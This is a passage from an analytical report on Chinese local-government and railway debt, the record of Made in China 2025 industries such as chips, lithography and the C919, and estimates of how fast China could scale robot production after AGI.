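
In 2020, then, land income could have paid interest of about 5% on everything the LGFVs owed. In 2025 it could have paid 1.4%, less than even the 1.8% the central government was paying on its ten-year bonds. The comparison is rough, because cities also spend land money on other things and LGFVs have some income of their own.

Land income fell because the housing market shrank. Housing investment dropped from 12.3% of GDP in 2020 to 6.1% in 2025, and developers had enough unsold homes for 30 months of sales. Central government transfers and extra bonds have filled part of the gap. Even so, many local governments have become cautious about spending, especially at the lower levels, reports AMRO, a body that monitors East Asian economies, in its *Annual Consultation Report China 2025* (2026).

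The model has weakened but not collapsed. The IMF estimates that LGFVs borrowed to build 7.1 trillion yuan of infrastructure in 2025, up from 6.4 trillion in 2020, although the total fell from 6.2% to 5.1% of GDP.

### The railway operator's accounts

High-speed rail's national operator, China State Railway Group, has a real business but not quite enough income. It had liabilities of 6.25 trillion yuan in June 2026, or 62% of its assets. The IMF's 177.5 trillion doesn't include its debt. In the first half of the year, it made a net profit of 1.85 billion yuan on revenue of 589 billion, a margin of 0.3%. Its past losses total more than 400 billion yuan.

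The company's cash flows in the first quarter of 2026 show how it pays for construction.

| January to March 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Cash earned from operations | 51 |
| Spent on construction and equipment | 130 |
| Repaid to lenders | 112 |
| Paid in interest and dividends | 25 |
| Borrowed | 166 |
| Received from shareholders | 18 |

The railways earned enough to pay interest and dividends twice over, but less than half of what they needed to repay old loans. Nearly all the construction money came from new borrowing, shareholders, or cash the railway operator already had. In September 2026 the operator offered a 10 billion yuan bond and planned to use all of it to restructure existing debt.

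Low interest rates make the debt manageable. The operator paid 6% on a 20-year bond in 2011 but 2.28% on a 30-year bond in August 2026. Its finance costs, which are mostly interest, were 33 billion yuan in the first quarter, about 11% of revenue and 9% less than a year earlier. One extra percentage point of interest on its loans and bonds of about 5.1 trillion yuan would eventually cost 51 billion yuan a year, far more than the company's annual profit.

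Direct subsidies look small, at 1.3 billion yuan for the quarter on the line of the accounts where Chinese companies normally record operating grants. The state also helps in less obvious ways. It puts in new capital, has guaranteed the operator's bonds through a state railway fund, and halves the tax on interest for companies that buy them.

The operator is slowly becoming less dependent on debt. It cut its debt-to-asset ratio by one percentage point in 2025, and its transport revenue passed 1 trillion yuan for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China Railway's transport revenue tops 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2026).

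### Busy lines and empty stations

The national totals combine very different lines. The company that owns the Beijing–Shanghai line distributed 7.51 billion yuan of profit for 2025, according to Quartr's *Beijing-Shanghai High-Speed Railway (601816) H2 2025 earnings summary*. That is four times what the national operator earned in the first half of 2026.

The operator's tax bill also suggests that some of its subsidiaries made large losses. In the first quarter of 2026, income tax took 93% of its pre-tax profit, although China's standard rate is 25%. Profitable subsidiaries probably owed tax on their own earnings, while others lost almost as much as those subsidiaries made. A 2019 study by Lawrence and colleagues found that the busiest 350 km/h lines could cover their running costs and debt payments from ticket revenue, while quieter 250 km/h lines barely covered their running costs.

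In 2024 Chinese media counted at least 26 high-speed stations that had closed or never opened, often because they were too remote.

Beijing had tightened the rules by then. In March 2021 the State Council told planners not to build a second high-speed line alongside one that was using less than 80% of its capacity. It also reserved the 350 km/h standard for main routes that linked large cities and could expect at least 25 million passengers a year. Annual rail investment then fell as low as 711 billion yuan before recovering to a record in 2025, according to figures in Chinascope's *China's Railway Investment Reaches Record High Despite Mounting Debt Concerns*. The rules probably explain part of the network's slower growth after 2020, though the pandemic also cut ridership and hurt the operator's finances.

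A line can lose money and still be worth building, because its economic return includes benefits the operator can't charge for, such as less crowded roads and time savings worth more to passengers than the price of a ticket. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the network as it stood in 2015 had an economic return of 8% a year, well above what they thought the money could have earned elsewhere.

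That estimate is good evidence that the early network was a sound investment. It is much weaker evidence about the lines built since, because the 2015 network was less than half its present length and included the most obvious routes. Many of the newer lines serve smaller cities or cross mountains, so their average return is probably lower.

Dividing all rail investment by the length of high-speed line opened makes the railways look more wasteful than they are. The 2025 totals in Caixin's *Energy Insider* (2026) work out to 315 million yuan per km, more than twice the World Bank's average for 350 km/h lines, but that money also paid for trains and ordinary lines. 环球网's *外媒报道称,中国下一代列车实验中创造896公里/小时新纪录* (2026) reports that the operator's plan for 2026 lists infrastructure separately, at 520 billion yuan. Even that figure includes ordinary lines and work on lines that will open in later years.

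### Did the borrowing pay for poor investments?

Some of the debt clearly paid for wasteful investment. Companies that can't cover their operating costs after years of borrowing have mostly built unprofitable things. Across the economy, state-owned companies' return on assets fell from 1.7% in 2018 to 1.1% in 2024, and the IMF blames state-led, debt-financed investment for weaker productivity. But private industrial companies' returns also fell, from 7.5% to 4.5%, so wasteful state investment can't be the whole explanation. Profit is also a poor measure of the value of a sewer or a rural road, which a city doesn't build to make money.

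None of this changes how long the projects took. A road with no traffic needs as much concrete as a busy one, and crews have to lay it just as fast to finish in the same time. Debt matters more for throughput, because local governments could only start so many projects at once by approving some they would have rejected if they had needed to repay the loans from income. China would have built less in those years if lenders had been stricter.

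A government in an emergency wouldn't be strict about repayment either. It would want drones or power lines whether or not they earned a profit, so the same loose lending could help it start quickly. It would still have to avoid the other kind of mistake, such as putting a factory where there are no workers.

### The case that money wouldn't be the limit

China borrows almost entirely in its own currency, from banks that the state mostly owns or controls. If it wants to pay for a factory, the central bank can create the yuan, or the government can tell a bank to lend. On this view, a mobilization runs out of welders, copper or imported chips long before it runs out of money.

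Beijing already does this on a small scale. For late 2025 and 2026, it arranged 500 billion yuan (0.4% of GDP) of new investment in strategic industries through its policy banks, with the central bank providing part of the money.

A much larger programme would also be cheap to finance at today's interest rates. Suppose the government borrowed an extra 10% of GDP, or 14 trillion yuan, in each of two years at 2% interest. The yearly interest on all 28 trillion would be

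28 trillion × 2% = 0.56 trillion yuan, or 0.4% of GDP

It also wouldn't have to borrow the full amount. Redirecting the 7.1 trillion yuan that LGFVs spend on infrastructure each year would cover half, but the local projects that money now funds would stop.

Foreign lenders couldn't easily interfere. China's total external debt was about $2.5 trillion in 2025, or 12.7% of GDP, and the government held $3.7 trillion in foreign reserves. The IMF expects public debt to keep rising, but it rates the overall risk as moderate because Chinese households and companies save so much.

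Global Times, a state newspaper, makes the simpler argument that China owes less than other large economies. It compares an IMF figure of about 107% of GDP for China with about 126% for the United States. But the 107% leaves out much of the LGFV debt. With all of it included, China's debt was already 127% of GDP in 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that China has more room to borrow. The stronger argument is about who China owes and in which currency.

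### How debt could still slow a mobilization

New money raises output only while the economy has people and machines to spare. China had some slack in 2025, when consumer prices were flat and youth unemployment was 16.5%, but the IMF estimates that the economy was producing only about 1% less than it could. A mobilization worth 10% of GDP would therefore have to take about 9% of GDP from household consumption, exports or other construction. If the government didn't divert those resources through taxes, rationing or orders to companies, rising prices would divert them in a less controlled way.

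Inflation would also make it harder to keep borrowing at 2%. Continuum Economics' *China* points out that Chinese financial controls already leave savers with low returns. If prices rose 10% a year while deposits paid 2%, savings would lose over 7% of their value annually, and people would try to move their money into goods, gold or foreign currency. The government could block many of these transfers, but that would take effort too.

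Shortages of workers and materials would cause this inflation even if China had no old debt. Old debt is a separate problem because losses on it would weaken the banks. If lenders lost 10% of what LGFVs owe, they would lose about 7 trillion yuan, almost 14 times the 520 billion yuan of new capital that the finance ministry and state-owned companies put into four large state banks in 2025. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2025), an assessment of the financial system, found that banks had adequate capital overall but that smaller banks were more vulnerable, particularly those with riskier businesses.

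Beijing could rescue the banks with new bonds or let them temporarily count bad loans as good, which it already allows to some extent. A run on banks therefore seems unlikely to stop a war effort. The more likely problem is that banks keep lending to failing companies, which then hold on to workers and materials that new factories need.

Local governments are a more immediate problem, because they carry out most of a buildout. When Beijing ordered a sudden rise in construction in 2008, cities borrowed much of the money through local government financing vehicles (LGFVs). That would be harder today, because banks have cut the credit available to LGFVs by about a quarter since 2024, according to Cheng, and in 2026 LGFVs repaid more to bond investors than they raised. Beijing would have to provide the money itself or relax controls that it has spent years tightening.

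Unpaid bills could slow a mobilization, especially in its first weeks. Hundreds of suppliers in Wuhan started work in 2020 with little or no contract negotiation, presumably because they trusted the state to pay. A contractor who is still waiting for money from a county's last industrial park may want cash before sending machines to the next one. The central government could solve this by paying in advance, and if it did, old debt would probably delay a mobilization by weeks or months rather than years.

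## Checking the industries where state direction was slow

Idle factories and old debts change the picture of industries that did grow quickly. The record also needs correcting for the industries that didn't.

Suppose a government names ten priority industries. Five reach their goals within five years, and the other five have still not reached them after fifteen. The government succeeded within five years half the time, and nobody knows how long the remaining industries will take. But someone who studies only the first five will report that this government can build an industry in five years.

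We can avoid this mistake by starting from a list that officials wrote before anyone knew the results. The best one is Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015 that named ten sectors. An advisory body then published more than 250 specific but officially non-binding targets for them in a document called the Green Book.

### How many targets China met

*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff report for a US congressional commission, concludes that China broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. The report's verdicts on 40 individual targets, added together, are less favorable.

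| Sector | Met | Mixed or unclear | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric and other new-energy vehicles | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Space | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Medicines and medical devices | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Electrical equipment, including solar and nuclear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ships | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Railway equipment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New materials | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Farm machinery | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 0 | 0 | 2 |
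| Chips | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Aviation | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 19 |

China clearly met 14 of the 40 targets, or 35%. Aviation's seven entries lower the figure, but without them it is still only 42%. Blaugher and colleagues reach "half" partly by counting space as a separate success, although the plan treated aviation and space as one sector.

MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, also finds only moderate success in five of the ten sectors, but it puts ships in that group because China missed a target for making high-tech ship equipment at home. South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025* reports that China had met most of the targets. According to NBC Connecticut, the European Chamber of Commerce in China concluded that the country had missed several key ones.

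A missed target doesn't necessarily mean slow growth, since some of the targets were very ambitious. It helps to calculate how much of the distance an industry covered:

share of distance covered = (result − start) / (target − start)

Chinese companies had 18% of their home market for industrial robots in 2015 and were supposed to have 70% by 2025. By late 2024 they had 52%.

(52 − 18) / (70 − 18) = 65%

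The number of robots installed in China each year also tripled over that period. If both figures count robots rather than money, Chinese companies' sales at home rose almost ninefold, doubling about every three years. The industry officially missed its target, but most countries would be satisfied with that growth.

The robot makers did much worse on difficult parts. China still imported about 70% of its actuators, which move a robot's joints, and 90% of its ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into precise straight-line movement. A forecast of robot production based on the number of assembly plants would not account for this reliance on imports.

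The list can also leave out successes. The Green Book set only vague goals for drones, but the Chinese company DJI now has almost 70% of the world's commercial drone market.

### Chips: plenty of money, uneven results

A lack of money wasn't the main reason China's chip industry fell short. State-led investment exceeded $150 billion between 2014 and 2024, about three times what the United States set aside under its CHIPS Act. The Green Book projected that Chinese suppliers would meet half of the country's demand by 2020, but they met 16.6%. Blaugher and colleagues expected that share to reach about 30% by the end of 2025.

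Some projects failed completely. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes a "rotten tail" problem, in which money gets stuck in ventures that have political backing but can't work technically. The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker founded in 2017 with plans to invest 128 billion yuan. It hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and bought an advanced machine from the Dutch company ASML. Then it ran short of money and mortgaged the machine to a bank. It closed in 2021 without reaching commercial production. Wuhan, which built the Leishenshan hospital in 12 days, could also provide a chip company with land and buildings, but the other things a chipmaker needs were harder to supply.

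China has done far better with older chips, which go into cars, appliances and many weapons. Its share of world capacity for making logic chips of the 28-nanometre (nm) generation or older rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Chipmakers could buy proven foreign machines for these factories, and bought many. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

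Even China's advanced chips depend on foreign machines. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7 nm chips with ASML machines designed for coarser patterns, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects, so SMIC gets fewer good chips from each silicon wafer.

### Twenty-four years of lithography

Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto wafers and are the hardest chipmaking tools to copy. China's main developer of them, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002, according to Yuan. The government named lithography a strategic technology in its 2006 long-term science plan.

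SMEE first planned to deliver a 28 nm machine at the end of 2021, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China is anticipating its first 28nm lithography machine*. In December 2023 one of its state-backed shareholders announced that the machine existed, then removed the claim from the announcement (Bloomberg's *Chinese Chip Gear Leader Achieves Key Breakthrough, Backer Says* (2023)). Tom's Hardware reports that no chipmaker has ever put this model into use.

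Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company set up in August 2023, got further with a different machine. It took over engineers from SMEE and from a start-up linked to the electronics company Huawei. By the end of July 2026 it had delivered its first five "immersion" machines, which sharpen the image by putting a thin layer of liquid over the wafer (DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)). Chipmakers are testing them and don't expect to use this type of machine in regular production before 2027, which would make the total lead time about 25 years, counting from 2002.

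The delivery still came sooner than some forecasters expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had put commercial-scale Chinese production of immersion machines in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines aren't commercial scale, because ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. But Aishengna reportedly plans to make 20 in 2027. If it manages that and then doubles output every year,

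time from 20 to 130 machines a year = log₂(130 / 20) = 2.7 years

so it would reach ASML's current output around 2030. If each doubling took two years, it would get there in 2032 or 2033. Both dates are earlier than the forecast, but they assume that everything goes well from here. Many critical components come from Japan, where delays have already limited output in 2026. Nobody has published the machine's speed or accuracy either, and a slow machine would count for only part of an ASML one.

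China is further behind in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which is needed to make the most advanced chips. In early 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype that produces EUV light. By August 2026 the prototype had not printed a pattern on a wafer, although more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

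Lithography may be weak evidence because for most of those 25 years Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML, so they had little reason to help a domestic supplier improve. Export controls have changed that. The share of equipment that China's chip factories buy from Chinese suppliers rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, beating the government's target of 30%, and officials now require at least half of the equipment for new factory capacity to come from domestic suppliers. The domestic share is over 40% for tools that etch wafers and deposit thin films, but only 18% for lithography. Urgency seems to have sped up the whole industry, but lithography is still the slowest part.

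### The C919 airliner

China set up a state-owned planemaker, COMAC, in 2008 to build a competitor to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. COMAC unveiled the C919 in 2015 and promised a first flight in 2016 and a first delivery in 2019. It first flew in 2017. The first customer received one in December 2022, and passengers first flew on it on 28 May 2023 (Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026)). The total lead time was about 15 years, close to the sixteen and a half for the Beijing–Shanghai railway.

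The big difference was in how fast output grew afterwards. China was opening thousands of kilometres of high-speed line a year soon after it opened the first lines, but COMAC had delivered only 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, an average of slightly less than one a month since the first delivery.

| Year | Planned deliveries | Actual deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 13 |
| 2025 | 75, later cut to 25 | 15 |
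| 2026 | about 28 | 5 by late April |

The 2025 and 2026 figures come from Chen's *Maker of China's C919 jet weighs supply chain weaknesses amid delivery delays*, except for the reduced target, which The Standard reports. COMAC's deliveries haven't improved much since April. They are down 35% in 2026, according to CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, published in December. Customers had ordered 1,061 C919s by September 2023, which would take about 70 years to build at the 2025 rate.

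The planes seem to work well enough, each averaging 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for the A320. COMAC is struggling to get the parts and workers to make more of them. Travel Extra's *COMAC slashes C919 delivery target by two thirds as supply chain creaks* lists 48 American suppliers, 26 European ones and only 14 Chinese. The engines come from CFM International, a French-American company, and the United States stopped exporting them for several weeks in 2025. A Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, was due by 2025, but Blaugher and colleagues reported in November 2025 that it had not yet flown on a C919.

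This might be less of an obstacle for a government that wanted military aircraft. Several countries, including China, make good military jet engines, but only three companies in the world make commercial ones. Airlines want engines that burn little fuel and run for years between overhauls, while an air force at war can accept higher costs and more frequent repairs.

### AI data centres and the chips inside them

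AI data centres combine things that China builds quickly with one that it builds slowly. The buildings are large sheds with cooling and power equipment. Local governments and companies announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 new centres were running by the end of 2024.

Electricity isn't a serious limit for China as a whole, although it can be in particular places. Chinese data centres of all kinds used roughly 100 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1% of the country's electricity. That is an average of 11 GW, while the solar panels China installed in 2025 alone should produce an average of 40 to 50 GW.

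Many of the new data centres, built in much the same kind of rush as China's solar factories, had few customers at first. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that as much as 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle. Some sites were far from the companies that might have used them, and some investors had little experience of running a data centre.

By September 2026 the problem was a shortage of chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, admitted that it couldn't make enough of its Ascend chips to meet demand (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Data centers with older chips can sit half-empty during such a shortage, because they are little use to a company that wants to train a large model on thousands of good chips.

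Huawei's output is hard to establish. In 2025 it reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, but actual production may differ from the plan. Its chairman Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is partly because American export restrictions have kept Nvidia's best products out of the market. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

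Huawei has brought forward the training version of its 960 chip by nine months, so it can evidently design chips quickly. Mass-producing them is harder because it depends on factories like SMIC's and the foreign lithography machines already installed there. More land, money or electricity wouldn't raise output much in the short run.

### What the fast industries had in common

Blaugher and colleagues find that China struggled where entry costs were high, where a few foreign companies kept the technology to themselves, where customers trusted foreign brands, and where progress depended on basic research. Someone judging a new product may find it easier to ask about five practical conditions. The entries below are rough judgments.

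| Product | Known or licensed design | Many rival makers | Small defects tolerable | Frequent repetition | Foreign equipment available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Merchant ships | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| High-speed rail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| C919 | Partly | No | No | Not yet | Yes, with interruptions | Slow |
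| Lithography machines | No | No | No | Not yet | Some parts | Slow |

Access to a working design best fits the pattern of fast and slow industries. Foreign train makers transferred their technology in return for orders, but ASML and the engine makers had no comparable reason to share theirs. Beijing also had less power to insist on transfers, because its export factories needed foreign chips and it didn't want to shut out the companies that made them.

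A company can start selling and learning from its customers sooner when they can tolerate defects. A solar panel that produces slightly less power than it should can still sell at a discount. In lithography, each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below, and ASML's current immersion machines keep the error to about 2.5 nm. SMEE won a government contract in December 2025 for a simpler machine with an allowed error of 15 nm. Chipmakers can't use that machine for advanced chips, even at a discount.

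Repetition is partly a result of success, so it is a less useful predictor than it looks. COMAC would learn faster if it built 75 planes a year, but it has to improve before it can build that many. Competition doesn't explain everything either, since a single ministry built the railways.

### Reactors, rockets and tractors

Nuclear reactors are a good test of this pattern. A few state-owned companies build them, and a serious defect could be disastrous, so they resemble airliners more than solar panels. Yet China grew its fleet from 18 reactors to 55 in ten years, doubling it about every six years. It had at least 22 more under construction in late 2025, 45% of the world total.

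China did have designs to work from, since the American company Westinghouse shared some of its technology voluntarily and China stole more. By 2020, Chinese companies had built a reactor with their own intellectual property and over 85% Chinese components. A known design and steady repetition can apparently be enough to succeed, even with little competition and no room for serious mistakes.

But individual reactors aren't especially quick to build. China completed an average of 3.7 a year, so

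time per reactor = 22 under construction / 3.7 a year = about 6 years

This figure is probably a little too high if builders have recently been starting more reactors than they finish. Still, an emergency order for more reactors would produce no electricity for several years. China's nuclear programme, like its railways, is fast because builders work on many projects at once.

Tractors are harder to explain, because the designs are well known, many Chinese companies make them, and foreign machines are easy to buy and study. Chinese brands have at least 90% of the home market for farm machinery, but foreign brands still have about 80% of high-end sales. This is probably because large farms can't risk a breakdown during the harvest, and companies such as John Deere offer better reliability, spare parts and repairs. Chinese subsidies haven't persuaded these customers to switch.

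The space programme moved faster than the pattern would suggest. State-owned organizations did most of the work and made only a few copies of each spacecraft, yet China landed a rover on Mars and brought back lunar samples on schedule, and it finished its space station only two years late. Rocket launches rose from an average of 16 a year before 2015 to 68 in 2024.

Unlike COMAC or the tractor makers, the space programme had decades of steady funding and a government customer that wouldn't buy from a foreign competitor. Weapons makers also have a captive customer, so their record may be closer to the space programme's than to the C919's. The space programme's record is less reassuring for a mobilization that depends on robots and AI chips, which require ball screws and lithography machines that ordinary factories can use to make good products in large numbers.

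## Estimating how fast China could mobilize after AGI

Forecasts of mobilization after AGI depend heavily on assumptions about robots, because AI that can do all cognitive work still can't do physical work by itself. The speed of a buildout would depend on how soon factories could make robots that can do that work, and on how much human workers could do in the meantime with AI directing them.

### A million robots a month

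In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at every cognitive task, in December 2027. The United States and China are setting up special economic zones by about the middle of 2028. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month, one year after superintelligence and perhaps only six months after the first zones. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Later AI would delay the buildout but not slow it, because the buildout begins only once the AI exists.

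The claim is less extreme than it sounds, because the million is both countries' combined output and includes "a variety of robots", not only humanoids. Many come from converted factories, much as American car factories switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, so people can build the first robots.

The scenario doesn't give China an advantage either. Both countries build at the same time, and China has only about 10% of the world's computing power for AI. But at least one later scenario puts China well ahead in industry, with a robot economy that doubles every month.

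The scenario's jump to a million robots a month in 2028 has to come mainly from converting factories. China expects to make just over 100,000 humanoids in 2026 (Zhang 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Going from 100,000 a year to 12 million takes almost seven doublings, which would take until 2033 at the scenario's rate of one doubling a year. That rate describes growth after the jump, when robots and factories make more robots and factories.

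### Where a one-year doubling comes from

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organization Forethought, estimated the doubling time in two ways. Their first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and machines they used. If all of that output were more buildings and machines, then

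doubling time = 1 / 0.48 = about 2 years

They think that AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, which brings it to a year or less.

Their second method asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do about $240,000 worth of work, and they put the cost of making one at $100,000:

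payback time = $100,000 / $240,000 a year = 5 months

They lengthen this to between one and two years, because rapid growth needs new factories and building them quickly costs more. They then shorten it back to about a year, because AI would do the thinking that robot makers now pay people to do.

Their final answer, "a few years, rather than months or decades", is more cautious than either calculation. They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents that have doubled about every two years. The corrected Chinese figures are fairly close to that. Solar wafer output doubled roughly every 29 months from 2020 to 2025, and the world's output of car batteries, most of them Chinese, doubled every 21 months.

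But a solar factory buys its machines, steel and electricity from an economy that is growing much more slowly. If the robot economy became as large as the human one, the mines, power stations and toolmakers would have to double every year or two as well, and no Chinese buildout has shown whether they could. *AI 2027* compares the robot economy to a car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, but cars can't replace the presses and paint shops needed to make more cars.

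Doublings could shorten to a month if robots get cheaper as factories make more of them, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. They guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the doubling time starts at one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After about five and a half years, doublings would take a month, and there would be 500 to 4,000 times as many robots as at the start. If it takes only one, their most favourable guess, doublings would reach that speed in a little under two years. Month-long doublings soon after AGI would therefore require a very large initial stock of robots, or a technology that makes costs fall much faster as production grows.

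### The shortage of precision gears

Denain and Rivière based their estimate on factories and parts. They imagined that robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027 and asked how many the world could be making by the end of 2030. They assumed that ordinary people manage everything and that robots don't help build robots.

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Achievable | More ambitious but plausible |
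|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

*AI 2027* describes production of a million robots a month. If all of them were humanoids, that rate would be slightly above the top of the plausible range and would be reached about two years sooner.

Assembly plants aren't the main obstacle. If we scale up Denain and Rivière's figures, making 12 million humanoids a year would require about 24 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 48,000 people to build them and 48,000 to 144,000 to run them. By comparison, more than 130,000 people worked on the Beijing–Shanghai railway alone.

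The obstacle is the precision gears, called reducers, that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if all of it went to humanoids.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Growth needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (for joints such as the hip) | 500,000 | 24-fold |
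| Cycloidal reducers (for joints such as the elbow) | 500,000 | 24-fold |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 | 12-fold |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1,250,000 | 10-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8-fold |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 5-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 3-fold |

Denain and Rivière think that reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a surge in demand, a range that includes 24-fold growth. Growing 24-fold in three years would mean doubling every eight months, as American fighter production did in World War II. Doing it in one year would mean doubling about every two and a half months. American synthetic rubber, the fastest of their wartime cases, grew 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, 24-fold growth takes just over two years, and the rubber industry had started from almost nothing.

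A shortage of machine tools could make this harder. Suppose the world has 10,000 machines for making such gears and toolmakers can deliver 1,500 more a year. To raise gear output 24-fold in two years, toolmakers would have to deliver 115,000 a year, 77 times as many. If the existing machines run for one shift a day, running all of them around the clock would cut this to about 23 times as many. Factories that make gears for petrol cars could perhaps convert some of their machines too. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and they don't need clean rooms.

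Designers can also use fewer gear reducers. A robot on wheels doesn't need knee joints, and Denain and Rivière note that good software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. But if most makers copied the complicated hands on Tesla's humanoid, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

A military mobilization might not need many humanoids. Drones have no comparable problem with gears. Ukraine's wartime demand raised production of small piloted attack drones to over 2 million a year, and that production began in workshops rather than ordinary factories. China could probably expand drone output within months, well before a new robot factory reached full production.

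### From decision to full output

The estimate below covers the first large wave of robot factories in China. The first column of figures assumes that ordinary managers run the project and use a robot that companies already make. The second assumes that AGI runs the project and designs a new robot.

| Stage | Ordinary managers, existing robot | AGI, new robot | Basis for the ordinary figure |
|---|---|---|---|
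| Decision, approval and site | 1–6 months | 1–2 months | Chinese record: Tesla took six months from agreement to groundbreaking |
| Design | none | 3–6 months | Design already exists |
| Converting or building factories | 6–12 months | 4–8 months | Chinese record |
| Expanding gear and parts supply | 12–18 months | 6–12 months | Denain and Rivière expect shortages to ease only after the first year or so |
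| Ramp-up | 6–12 months | 3–6 months | Chinese record: Tesla's first phase in Shanghai took at most a year |
| Total | 19–36 months | 13–26 months | |

The totals leave out the factory stage because crews can build factories while suppliers expand, which takes longer. The lower figure for approval assumes an emergency in which officials put the project first. All the AGI figures are guesses, and the one for parts is the most doubtful because toolmakers must expand before gear makers can.

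For ordinary managers, the table's range of one and a half to three years is consistent with Denain and Rivière's three-year estimate. A new robot without AGI would take much longer. COMAC, for example, took seven years from its founding to unveil its first C919 airliner. With AGI, a new robot would take one to two years in total, and the shorter end is close to the pace in *AI 2027*. But the table only estimates when the new factories would reach their planned output, which could still be far below a million robots a month if the gear makers had expanded fivefold instead of 24-fold.

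### Did state direction cause the speed?

The record only partly supports giving the state most of the credit for China's past speed, as people usually do when they project that speed onto a future mobilization. Subsidies explain only part of China's growth in shipbuilding and solar power, and Japan, under an elected government, built its first high-speed railway about as fast as China did.

Whether officials or companies deserve the credit for China's speed may not matter much for a forecast, since China would still have both after AGI. CATL and Tesla both built much more slowly in Europe than Tesla did in Shanghai, so something about building in China saves time, and an emergency wouldn't remove it.

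The more serious objection is that mobilization would change how China builds. A wartime government might choose one robot and order every company to make it, instead of letting many companies compete. This would avoid much duplication, because in 2025 China had more than 140 humanoid makers with over 330 models. But if the chosen robot was poor, no better one would be in production. The government could reduce this risk by ordering from several rivals and expanding those that delivered working robots, although that would use more engineers and take longer to standardize parts.

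### The humanoid drive of June 2026

The industries China built quickly mostly had a proven design to copy, and nobody yet has a proven design for a humanoid robot that can do general work. A government drive that began in June 2026 gives some idea of how well China's usual methods work without such a design.

On 9 June the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies published a joint notice on training humanoid and other AI-controlled robots in real workplaces, reproduced in full in *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026). The two agencies told ten provinces and cities to choose at least 20 workplaces each, and central state-owned companies to choose at least ten each. A workplace can be as small as a single factory workstation. Plans were due by 30 June and results by 30 November. At each site, the employer, a robot maker, parts suppliers and researchers form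 a team. The employer or an outside tester then measures the robot's success rate, the time it saves, its safety and whether it is worth the money. Robots that pass go into regular use there and at similar sites.

The ministries want more than 100 valuable uses for robots by the end of 2026, and the capacity to deploy robots, including four-legged ones, on the scale of 10,000. Shao Hao, who runs a robotics laboratory at the phone maker Vivo, said the main purpose was to move companies from demonstrations to real tasks (Tian, *From dance to factory floor*, 2026). Shared training sites are also meant to keep companies from building duplicate facilities, a problem the solar industry had too (Gasgoo, *Real-World Training! Two Departments Jointly Launch Special Campaign for Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

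The drive started quickly. Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, said on 19 October that companies were testing or using robots in more than 300 kinds of work. That is three times the target, but that count includes tests, and Zhang's report of the briefing has no figure for how many robots do regular work.

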